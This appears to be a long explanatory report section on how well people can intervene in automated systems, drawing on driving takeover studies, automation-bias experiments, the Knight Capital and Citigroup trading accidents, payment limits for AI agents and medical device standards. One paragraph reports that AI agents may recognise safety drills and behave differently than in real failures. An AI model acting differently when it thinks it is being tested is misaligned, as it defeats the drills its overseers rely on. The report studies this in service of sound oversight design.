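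A carmaker wants to know about millions of drivers, so it tests many people once each. A company with two clerks supervising its AI agent already knows whom to test, but it needs to test each clerk many times, at moments she doesn't expect, because her situation varies. She may be busy or on the phone, or the last fifty alerts may have been false. Twenty passes on a quiet morning would show little about whether she can stop the agent under those conditions.

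### What counts as a pass

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues) describes a test that BMW ran on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty drivers used a system that steered while their hands were off the wheel, although they still had to watch the road. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat could make the car drift towards the shoulder. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent warning and, later in the drive, another without one.

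Videos of two drivers were missing. The other 18 put their hands on the wheel and began to steer between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the car started to drift. They reacted faster with the warning, even though the drift without the warning always came second, when they already knew the car could drift. Nobody crashed or started swerving, and Witt and colleagues conclude that all the drivers could control both drifts.

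By the formula above, 18 passes out of 18 support a share of 84.7%, just short of the code's 85%. The result also depends on a generous definition of a pass. Several drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which was harmless because the safety driver had made sure the shoulder was clear. Some steered back so hard that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car. If, for example, three of the 18 had failed under a stricter rule, the data would have supported a share of only about 62%.

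The choice of moment matters even more. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention. BMW did this deliberately, to separate the difficulty of the fault from the state of the driver, but a risk rating needs both. If *a* is the share of time that drivers are attentive,

*c = a × c(attentive) + (1 − a) × c(inattentive).*

The test provides evidence only about *c(attentive)*. If drivers are attentive 90% of the time and always succeed when attentive, *c* could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on how often they succeed during the other 10%.

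The car's attention-monitoring system issued a first reminder after the driver had looked away for 3 to 5 seconds, an urgent request to take over 4 seconds later, and began to stop the car 4 seconds after that. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 90 to 160 metres before the first reminder. Such monitoring can end a long lapse in attention, but it does little about a drift that begins during a short glance at a phone. Similarly, a company that checks every hour whether its clerk is at her desk can do little about a problem that begins while she is away between checks.

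In interviews after the drive, 8 of the 18 participants said the system was responsible for the driving. Seven of these eight had never used such a system. Four participants believed the car would always warn them early if they had to intervene. These beliefs made no visible difference during the test, since everyone watched the road and reacted quickly. They might matter more after several months, because a driver who counts on a warning has less reason to keep watching.

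*Mode confusion* is a mismatch between a user's understanding of a system and the system's actual behaviour. Researchers first studied it in aviation, where a pilot might assume that the autopilot is holding the altitude after it has switched to another mode. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) trace it to errors about what the system is doing, how it works in general, or what its limits mean for safety. A clerk supervising a payments agent could make any of these errors. She might wrongly believe that the agent has paused when it is waiting for the bank, that it checks changed bank details, or that a 10-minute hold leaves her time to finish a phone call first.

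Confusion is difficult to measure. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that a slow response may also come from tiredness or inattention, and that questionnaire answers depend on how people interpret the questions. They describe a combined approach that tests what users know and records where they look and how they drive. The BMW test shows why this is useful, since researchers with only the videos would have missed the wrong beliefs, while many drivers would have seemed unfit to supervise the car from the interviews alone.

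### How long drivers need to take over

At automation level 3, drivers may do something else until the car asks them to take over. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do so. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone. They responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

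Intervention time therefore depends partly on the time to harm. Drivers who see an obstacle close ahead hurry, while those with plenty of time use some of it to put down the phone and look around. So response times from leisurely tests are too long for emergencies, and those from emergencies are too short for faults that don't look urgent. Most errors by AI agents probably don't look urgent; for example, a wrong payment looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

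Several recent experiments concern such silent failures, in which the automation stops working properly without alerting anyone. In *Under pressure*, participants worked on a word search while a simulated automated car drove. When the turn signals failed silently, six drivers took back control. When the car announced a failure, nine did. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that announcements help. It is better evidence that people don't always intervene after a failure, since 32 drivers went back to their word search after the silent one. Carrying on may have been reasonable, because a car without turn signals can still steer and brake, but a rating that assumes the driver will take over after every fault would be wrong here.

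A quick response can also be a bad one. Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, therefore propose that trained raters watch videos of drivers taking over and give each takeover a single score for how well the driver steers, controls the speed and signals to other road users. Supervisors of AI agents could be scored in a similar way, because response time alone would give full marks to a clerk who panics and stops every payment in the company. The score could cover whether the supervisor stopped the right process, left legitimate work running and told the people affected.

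The industry has since written guidance for cars that drive themselves for longer. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) gives developers of level 3 and level 4 systems 155 main questions. One is whether they can approve the system's controllability from customer tests or expert assessments, including whether drivers take over when they have to and how their behaviour changes over time. Developers don't have to answer yes to every question, but should document their reasons. The code also recommends that a level 3 car have a planned reaction if the driver doesn't take over, such as stopping by itself. This assumes that a driver will fail to respond sooner or later, and it is sensible to assume the same of a clerk.

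### Whether automation makes people worse at stepping in

If automation works well, people have less to do and less practice at doing it. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people had less work and performed better as long as the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse than people who had used less of it. Their performance was most likely to suffer when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as AI agents do.

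This result matters for risk ratings because it links two quantities that the formula for expected harm treats separately. Suppose a company replaces a tool that makes 10 dangerous errors a year with an agent that makes 2. If its staff caught 90% of the tool's errors but catch only 40% of the agent's, the number of errors that get through rises from 1 a year to 1.2, so the agent is slightly more dangerous even though it makes a fifth as many errors. If the staff catch half of the agent's errors, 1 a year gets through, the same as with the tool.

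Jamieson and Skraaning disputed whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that they did not find the expected trade-off in studies of professional operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that these studies were not a proper test of the effect. The disagreement is partly about method. Experiments with professional crews are expensive and usually small, so they can easily miss a real effect, while experiments with students on simple tasks can find an effect that training and teamwork would remove.

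Both results may well be right for the people they concern. Control-room operators train for failures, follow written procedures and work in crews whose members check one another. A clerk who supervises a payments agent between other duties has none of this, so her situation is probably closer to the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined. A company could make it more like a control room by rehearsing failures and giving a second person the authority to stop the agent, but it shouldn't assume the control-room result unless it provides the same conditions.

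### People who review what an AI proposes

In most of the driving studies, people have difficulty responding before something bad happens. With AI systems that give advice or ask for approval, people often have enough time but don't notice that anything is wrong. Some of the clearest experiments on this second problem come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists also fell, from about 82% to about 46%. For controllability, this means that even experts looking directly at the evidence caught fewer than half of the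 wrong suggestions.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training prevents this. All 44 doctors had taken a course that covered how to evaluate language model output critically. They then diagnosed written cases with access to chatbot advice. For half the doctors, the advice on some cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The errors therefore affected doctors despite their training. The course may have reduced the effect, but the experiment had no untrained group to compare with.

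Approving an agent's actions is a slightly different task, because the person has to judge a plan as well as a conclusion. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. Involving users during execution helped when the plan was good. But plans that only seemed plausible easily misled people into trusting the agent when they shouldn't have.

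This suggests that an approval step works best when the person can see the error in the request itself. If an agent asks to pay €50,000 to a supplier who normally receives €5,000, the clerk can spot the problem from the request. If a forged email has changed the bank details, the request shows the right supplier, the right amount and an account number that she has no reason to remember. Giving her an hour instead of ten minutes won't help unless she uses the time to check the number against another source.

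The driving and review experiments therefore measure different parts of the same probability, because a clerk has to both recognise an error and stop it in time. Under the assumptions used earlier, her chance of finishing within the bank's 10-minute hold is 88%. If she recognises only 46% of errors, as the very experienced radiologists did, and the two are independent, *c* falls to about 40%. A test that begins with an obvious alarm would measure only the 88%, and a test without a deadline would measure only the 46%, so either would overstate *c*.

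### Interventions that do harm

People also overrule machines that are right. Whether a reviewer reduces the total number of errors depends on how often this happens. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of these errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct outputs, the remaining error rate is

*e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.*

The reviewer improves on the AI only if *e × c* is greater than *(1 − e) × w*. For a system that is wrong 3% of the time and a reviewer who catches 85% of its errors, *w* must stay below 2.6%. For a better system that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches half of its errors, *w* must stay below 0.5%. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil, so a rate of reviewer error that was once acceptable can make review harmful.

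*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Adding a person to a more accurate AI therefore often lowers accuracy, and removing that person could reduce errors.

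But the number of errors isn't the same as risk, because errors differ in cost. If a missed error costs *H* and a wrong intervention costs *D*, review is worthwhile, before paying the reviewer, when

*e × c × H > (1 − e) × w × D.*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and would lose the company €5,000, and the clerk catches half of these. If wrongly stopping a genuine payment costs only a €20 late fee, she can stop one genuine payment in eight and still break even. In medicine, a doctor who wrongly blocks a treatment can harm the patient as badly as one who lets a wrong treatment through. If a clinical system is highly accurate, doctors can therefore make far fewer mistaken overrides before overriding does more harm than good.

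The effect of a wrong intervention also depends on what the person does. In the experiments on advice, people usually replace the machine's answer with their own, so a wrong intervention produces a wrong answer. Someone who only pauses an agent and checks with a colleague delays a correct action without replacing it. Where delay does little harm, the results on human-AI combinations are therefore a weak reason to remove the ability to pause. They are a stronger reason not to require people to redo every decision when the machine already makes it better.

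### Rare faults, long shifts and many agents

Most laboratory studies use small groups of fairly young volunteers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study of partially automated driving, had 24 participants aged 23 to 36 from a Dutch university's community. The paper acknowledges that this limits how far the results apply to other people. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of silent failures, had 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who already had driving automation or were familiar with it. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) started with 31 people, two of whom dropped out from simulator sickness. These samples are suitable for comparing two warning designs but much less so for estimating what share of all drivers will respond in time.

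Simulators have a similar limitation. *Transition to Manual contrasting simulator with on road control* distinguishes physical validity from behavioural validity. A simulator can closely resemble a real car without making people behave as they would on the road, where a mistake can kill them. When researchers ran the same usability experiment in a simulator and in a real car on a test track, the simulator was good at showing which designs had problems but not how serious they were. Similarly, if a company tests its staff on a copy of its payment system, the test can show that one alert is better than another, but the percentage of faults that staff catch may be different on a working day.

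The biggest difference between these experiments and real work is how often something goes wrong. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 drivers each completed drives of about 15 minutes, and the automation failed near the beginning or the end of one of them. A payments agent that goes wrong twice a year fails about once in every 1,000 working hours, which is about 4,000 times less often than once per drive. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce that rate. Participants also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen, whereas a clerk who has seen only correct payments for five months has little reason to keep watching.

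Even trained professionals can respond less well than expected, as pilots did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Injecting harmless faults during ordinary work would come closer to real conditions. At one test a week, 29 passes in a row would take a little over half a year and support a success rate of 90%. Weekly tests would also keep the clerk more alert than real faults do, so the result would apply only as long as the company kept testing her. That is a good reason to continue the tests and to keep other safeguards even if she passes.

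Another difficulty with tests that use a misbehaving agent instead of a scripted fault is that the agent may recognise the drill and not behave as it would in a real failure. Its supervisors would then practise on the wrong problem. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A scripted fault avoids this difficulty but covers only the failures that somebody has thought of.

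Most of these experiments give one person one machine to watch, while companies may give one person dozens of agents. If the agents fail independently, two faults will rarely overlap. For example, fifty payments agents that each go wrong twice a year produce about one fault every 20 working hours. But agents that share a model or receive the same update can fail together. Suppose ten of them start sending wrong payments at once. The clerk needs 5 minutes to notice and understand the problem, then 1.5 minutes to deal with each agent. Even if she immediately realises that all ten have the same fault, she stops the third after 9.5 minutes and the fourth after 11. The bank holds payments for only 10 minutes, so by then it has begun to release the fourth agent's payments. A single control that halts all ten would let her stop them within the hold, though it would also stop any agents that were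 working correctly.

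## Finance: automated trading and payments

Trading firms already rely on software that acts faster than anyone can follow. Records of two accidents at these firms are detailed enough to show how the time for intervention was used up. Neither accident involved an AI agent, but in both, software turned a single mistake into a long series of trades that people then had to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

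Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settled case against the firm, puts the loss at over $460 million, compared with $440 million in Srivastava and Sah's disputed calculation.

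The trouble came from an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped the function once a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but mistakenly left out the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The new software reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, so customer orders sent to the eighth server started Power Peg, and the counter no longer stopped it.

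| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these e-mails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Senior staff see a large position building up in an account that holds unmatched trades |
| The next 45 minutes or so | Technology staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new software from the seven correct servers, which activates Power Peg there too |
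| The end of the 45 minutes | Knight stops sending orders. It holds about $3.5 billion of shares it never meant to buy and has sold about $3.15 billion of shares it never meant to sell |

The e-mails gave Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before it could do any damage, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, senior staff noticed the problem quickly but struggled to understand it. Their monitoring screen showed positions without the limits that applied to them, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

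Seeing that the position was far too large was reason enough for Knight's staff to disconnect the router, even without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so switching it off would have held up genuine orders, which may have made people hesitate. Trying to repair the router while it was live was much riskier than pausing it, because a wrong guess about the cause could, and did, make the problem worse.

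The SEC's figure gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had accrued evenly, a stop after five minutes would have saved about $409 million. An early stop would probably have saved even more, because the failed repair increased the number of wrong orders partway through, and a very large position usually costs more per share to get rid of than a small one.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

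On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order's path through Citigroup's systems almost minute by minute.

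The trader checked the order but looked at only one of the fields that showed its value. That field depended on a price feed that was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. The soft block about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, said only that the value could not be found. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks without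 scrolling down. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Nothing had reached the market yet. The trader was in the loop, with as much time as they wanted and the correct total on the screen, and still approved an order more than 3,000 times too large. Automatic controls stopped most of it:

| Part of the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks before the final confirmation | $248 billion |
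| Not accepted by the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Selling began at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and the monitoring screen showed that they all came from one trader. The team that normally watched this screen was on leave. Instead of escalating the alerts, the team covering for it called trading desks and searched the news to find out why European markets were falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. This team sent an e-mail about the remaining eight at 09:31, 20 minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later.

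The trader found the error at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million. Of the nearly 14 minutes between the first sale and the cancellation, about ten passed before the trader noticed the error. If somebody had acted on the first alerts and cancelled the order in the same three and a half minutes, the loss would have been about $12 million, assuming losses grew at an even rate. The actual saving is hard to estimate because prices fell sharply in the first five minutes.

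The trading algorithm also gave people more time to intervene, because it spread the sales over the rest of the day to get a good average price. When the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If it had sold everything immediately, noticing the mistake at 09:07 would have helped much less.

Citigroup's three and a half minutes also help to estimate how much of Knight's loss happened too fast for people to prevent. If someone had stopped Knight's router that soon after the open, the firm would still have lost about $36 million at the average rate, and better staff or clearer procedures could not easily have prevented that. The other $424 million accrued after a prompt person could have stopped the system. The router's controllability therefore depends on the size of the loss considered, because people could not have reacted in time to prevent a $10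 million loss but had ample time to prevent a $400 million one.

### Limits that act before a person can

Rules for automated trading mostly try to prevent losses that happen too fast for people to stop. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price, size or similarity to earlier orders suggests an error. A broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, so it couldn't block orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

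Knight had set a suitable limit, $2 million, on the account where the unwanted position built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The purchases and sales together came to $6.65 billion. At an even rate, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. If a person had stopped the router after one minute, the position would already have reached almost $150 million. Knight's total loss was about 7% of the position. A loss of the same percentage on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

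With an automatic limit, the position when trading stops is

*the smaller of the limit and (trading rate × intervention time).*

Once the software reaches the limit, people's reaction time no longer matters. Car engineers take the same approach when they limit unwanted acceleration. The rules require limits that are "appropriate" or "reasonably designed". The firm chooses the figures, and the regulator can object. The rules do not assign trading software a controllability class or a tier like the one in Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme.

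That leaves plenty of room for bad limits. Citigroup's hard block on each stock in an order was $2 billion, which it cut to $250 million three days after the accident. It had no hard block in London on the total value of an order, although its New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The New York limit was $4 billion, and it is clear from both regulators' accounts that it would have stopped the whole order. But it would still have let through a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader wanted.

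A limit on each action also does little against many small ones. Suppose the company with the payments agent blocks any single payment above €10,000. An agent that sends €5,000 to a fraudster every minute never triggers the block. A limit of €10,000 in any ten minutes would stop it after two payments, but an agent that sends €9,000 every ten minutes would stay under that limit too, and the company would lose about €1.3 million in a day. It would also need a daily limit and someone to review the payments before that limit resets.

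Staff can also loosen limits over time. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. The FCA concluded that the 5% threshold would have suspended more orders. According to the PRA, traders using another Citigroup trading system changed a control on maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the required approval. A limit on an AI agent would be similarly weak if the agent, or the team that wants it to work faster, could change it.

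Despite these weaknesses, a limit on total exposure can protect against faults nobody has anticipated, unlike fixing faults one by one. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. A firm-wide limit would have covered orders from Power Peg even if nobody had foreseen that fault.

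### Stopping, restarting and half-finished trades

EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A kill function might have saved Citigroup's trader some of the time spent on failed attempts to cancel, but it would not have shortened the ten minutes before the trader noticed the error.

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally triggers an automatic 15-minute halt in all shares, which gives people time to work out what is happening. The halt protects the market more than the firm that made the mistake. During Citigroup's accident, the main index for continental Europe fell by just over 4%, which would not have reached a 7% threshold. Knight bought some shares and sold others, so an index could have stayed almost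 flat even though the prices of 37 shares moved by more than 10%.

Automatic suspensions divide the work between software and people more usefully than a kill function does. When Citigroup's price control suspended a stock, trading in it stayed suspended until staff released it. The software made the urgent decision, and staff could take as long as they needed to decide whether to restart. An AI agent that exceeds a limit could wait for its supervisor in the same way. Where delay is harmless, the company would not lose money if the supervisor were slow.

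Delay can be harmful, and a block can leave a transaction half finished. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it, and 2 million shares went through before the closing auction ended. They found the rejected sale only afterwards. The purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

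The automatic limit left the firm fairly safe, with neither trade done, and the people who intervened made it less safe. They didn't know that the two orders belonged together. The trader hadn't told them, and their monitoring software neither linked the orders nor sorted its alerts by size. Someone who restarts a suspended AI agent could easily make the same mistake, for example by approving a currency purchase without knowing that the agent had also planned a sale to hedge it. The request for approval should therefore show the whole transaction.

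### AI agents under rules written for people

AI agents make these problems harder because their mistakes can look normal. Knight's router produced far too many trades, and Citigroup's order was far too large, so fairly simple limits could catch both. An agent that misunderstands a client's wishes may buy the wrong shares in a normal quantity, which such limits would not catch.

The FCA's board commissioned *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) to assess how AI could change retail finance. The review reports that more than half of the firms in a recent survey were testing or using agents, mostly for limited tasks and under human oversight. Mills expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high-value or matter a lot to a customer. The review's recommendations are not yet FCA policy.

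Mills uses Feng's five user roles to identify where existing UK rules will become harder to apply. One of these rules, the Senior Managers Regime, makes named executives personally responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. Mills considers it effective when people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or decide on its recommendations, but harder to apply when they only approve what an agent has prepared. When people only observe, the firm may struggle to show that anyone has meaningful control, even though the executive is still accountable.

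People can therefore remain accountable for an agent after they can no longer control it. Having to answer for a loss gives an executive a good reason to insist on limits and tests beforehand, but it doesn't shorten the intervention time once an agent has gone wrong. Knight's chief executive had signed the required certification less than five months before the accident, believing that the firm's controls complied.

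The main change for customers is what they consent to. Current open banking rules require a person to click "approve", but an agent that manages someone's savings may act days or weeks after its owner last gave it instructions. Mills therefore proposes standards for *mandates*, which set out what an agent may do, up to what limit, and how its owner can withdraw permission. UK finance has no common standards of this kind yet. How a customer revokes permission depends on the platform, and a bank that receives an instruction from an agent has no standard way to check who authorised it or whether it comes from an impostor.

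Uncertainty about who pays for an agent's mistakes may keep people involved for a while. Mills expects a bank that can't tell who would bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm every step. This protects the bank legally, but customers could start dismissing the prompts without reading them, as was possible with Citigroup's pop-up window. Asking only about payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse would give customers fewer chances to intervene but make each one more useful.

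Lending gives people more time before an agent acts but much less information about whether the agent's decision was right. A bank can usually wait a few hours before paying out a loan, so a person could review each one. But a mistake may become visible only when the borrower stops paying, many months later, after the agent has approved thousands more loans. Watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong is therefore a weak safeguard. Checking a random sample of loans before the money goes out would probably reveal a fault much sooner.

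Mills warns that when many firms use the same model, an update can change its behaviour slightly at all of them, and each firm may see too little to act on. The review recommends that the FCA build AI tools to look for such patterns across firms, and that the authorities consider a joint plan for responding to AI incidents. Mills says the FCA's own agents should prepare decisions for human supervisors to approve, and the supervisors should not become mere observers.

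### When a payment becomes final

Withdrawing an agent's mandate doesn't reverse payments it has already made. *Settlement* is the step at which money or securities change hands. Once a payment has settled, the sender normally can't cancel it and must rely on the recipient to return the money or on somebody else to cover the loss. The clerk who watches the payments agent can stop a wrong payment only because the bank's 10-minute hold comes before settlement.

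The payment systems that suit agents may shorten that period. Mills considers faster and programmable payments important if agents are to pay on a large scale. Payments that settle within seconds would leave the clerk no time to step in. Programmable payments could give her some of that time back, because they can carry conditions. The company could let payments to familiar accounts settle at once and hold only those to new or changed accounts. If two of the agent's 100 daily payments are held, the clerk has time to phone both suppliers, and the other 98 arrive without delay. This would catch the forged email about changed bank details, but not a wrong amount sent to the right supplier.

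Agents already make too many payments for staff to review one by one. According to figures that Mills cites, the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February 2026, or about 200 a second. Customers could perhaps have reviewed their own payments, since the service had 100 million users, who averaged little more than one payment each.

If customers stop checking, spending limits can still protect them individually, but a fault in a shared agent could affect all of them at once. With a limit of €20 per customer, 100 million customers could together lose €2 billion. A provider would therefore also need a limit on total spending across customers, just as Citigroup needed a limit on the whole order as well as on each stock.

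## Medicine: devices that act before a clinician can

Some medical devices give insulin automatically while the people who could step in are asleep or in another building, and a dose can't be taken back once it is in the patient's body. Medical standards have no counterpart to the controllability class that carmakers use under ISO 26262. Instead, the chance that a clinician or patient intervenes is part of a broader probability, so it is hard to tell how much a finished risk rating depends on it.

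### Severity and two probabilities

ISO 14971 is the general risk management standard for medical devices. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), combines the severity of harm with its probability, as usual, but leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to manufacturers.

ISO's guidance on applying the standard, reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), describes an optional way to split the probability of harm in two:

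*P = P1 × P2*

*P1* is the probability of a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to a hazard, and *P2* is the probability that this situation leads to harm. In one of the guidance's examples, a wire inside a device loses its insulation and a user then opens the cover. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate events gives a *P1* of 1 in 100,000. *P2* is 1 in 10 for an unpleasant shock and 1 in 1,000 for death, so the overall probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

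A clinician's judgement is usually part of *P2*. In another of the guidance's examples, a laboratory analyser reports a falsely high blood sugar level because its manufacturer calibrated it wrongly. The hazardous situation begins when the clinician receives the result. *P2* then depends on whether the clinician believes the result, whether they act on it, and whether the action harms the patient. With invented probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, *P2* is 6%. If the same reading goes straight to an insulin pump, nobody can doubt it or decide against treatment, so *P2* rises to 30%.

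The guidance expects clinicians to question large errors, such as a result no living patient could have, and to accept plausible ones. Software that rejects impossible readings could therefore replace part of the clinician's check. It wouldn't catch plausible errors, but the clinician would have missed many of those too.

*P2* is not a reliable measure of controllability, because manufacturers choose where the hazardous situation begins. If it begins when a pump delivers too much insulin, the chance that the patient wakes up and eats sugar lowers *P2*. If it begins when her blood sugar is dangerously low, that chance lowers *P1* instead. The overall risk is the same as long as the manufacturer counts her response only once, but two manufacturers could report very different values of *P2* for equally controllable pumps.

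Software makes the calculation harder because there is no agreed method for estimating how often it will fail. IMDRF (2025), a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, much as US weapons engineers do, and estimating the risk from other factors if possible. This gives human intervention more weight. But if the manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO's guidance is to judge the risk by severity alone. A pump would then get the same rating whether it is next to a nurse or in the home of someone who lives alone.

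### Classes and categories for software

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, has three safety classes. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, defines them by the worst harm the software could contribute to once the manufacturer has taken account of protection from outside the software:

| Class | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
| A | None, or an acceptable risk |
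| B | An unacceptable risk of non-serious injury |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

The outside protection can be hardware, separate software or "health care procedures", so a nurse who checks every dose can count as protection. Suppose the dosing software in a hospital pump could kill a patient, but the manufacturer considers the risk acceptable because a nurse approves each dose. The software is then in class A. If the pump starts dosing without approval and no other outside protection replaces the nurse, the software moves to class C.

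That is a much stronger response to the loss of human control than most scoring schemes for AI agents have. However, the class changes only when the risk crosses the manufacturer's own limit. If the risk is unacceptable even when nurses catch half of the errors, the software is already in class C and stays there when the nurses are removed. The manufacturer may also not learn that a hospital has stopped checking doses, in which case the software keeps a class based on those checks.

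According to the Johner Institute, the 2015 version of the standard was still current in July 2026, and its successor may not appear until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that would replace the three classes with two levels, merging classes B and C into the higher one. Whether outside protection is good enough would then matter even more, because it would largely determine which level applies.

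Regulators also need to know how much a patient's care depends on the software. IMDRF (2014) has four categories for software that is a medical device in its own right, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact):

| Patient's situation | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software *informs* care if its output doesn't trigger action soon, and *drives* care if it guides the next test or treatment. It *treats or diagnoses* if a person or connected device acts on the output immediately or in the near term. For example, an app that photographs a skin lesion to supplement a doctor's other information is in category III, while software that diagnoses whether the lesion is malignant is in category IV.

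The categories aren't directly based on whether anyone can stop the software. Category IV includes a program that analyses brain scans so that doctors can choose a stroke treatment. The program would stay in Category IV even if it started the treatment itself.

Controllability has some influence on how serious a situation is rated. One reason for rating a situation as serious instead of critical is that the user has time to notice a wrong recommendation. A serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists. This rule is especially relevant to devices at home, but IMDRF do not seem to apply it consistently. One of their category III examples is an app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. The rule would put this app in category IV unless a specialist supports the sleeper.

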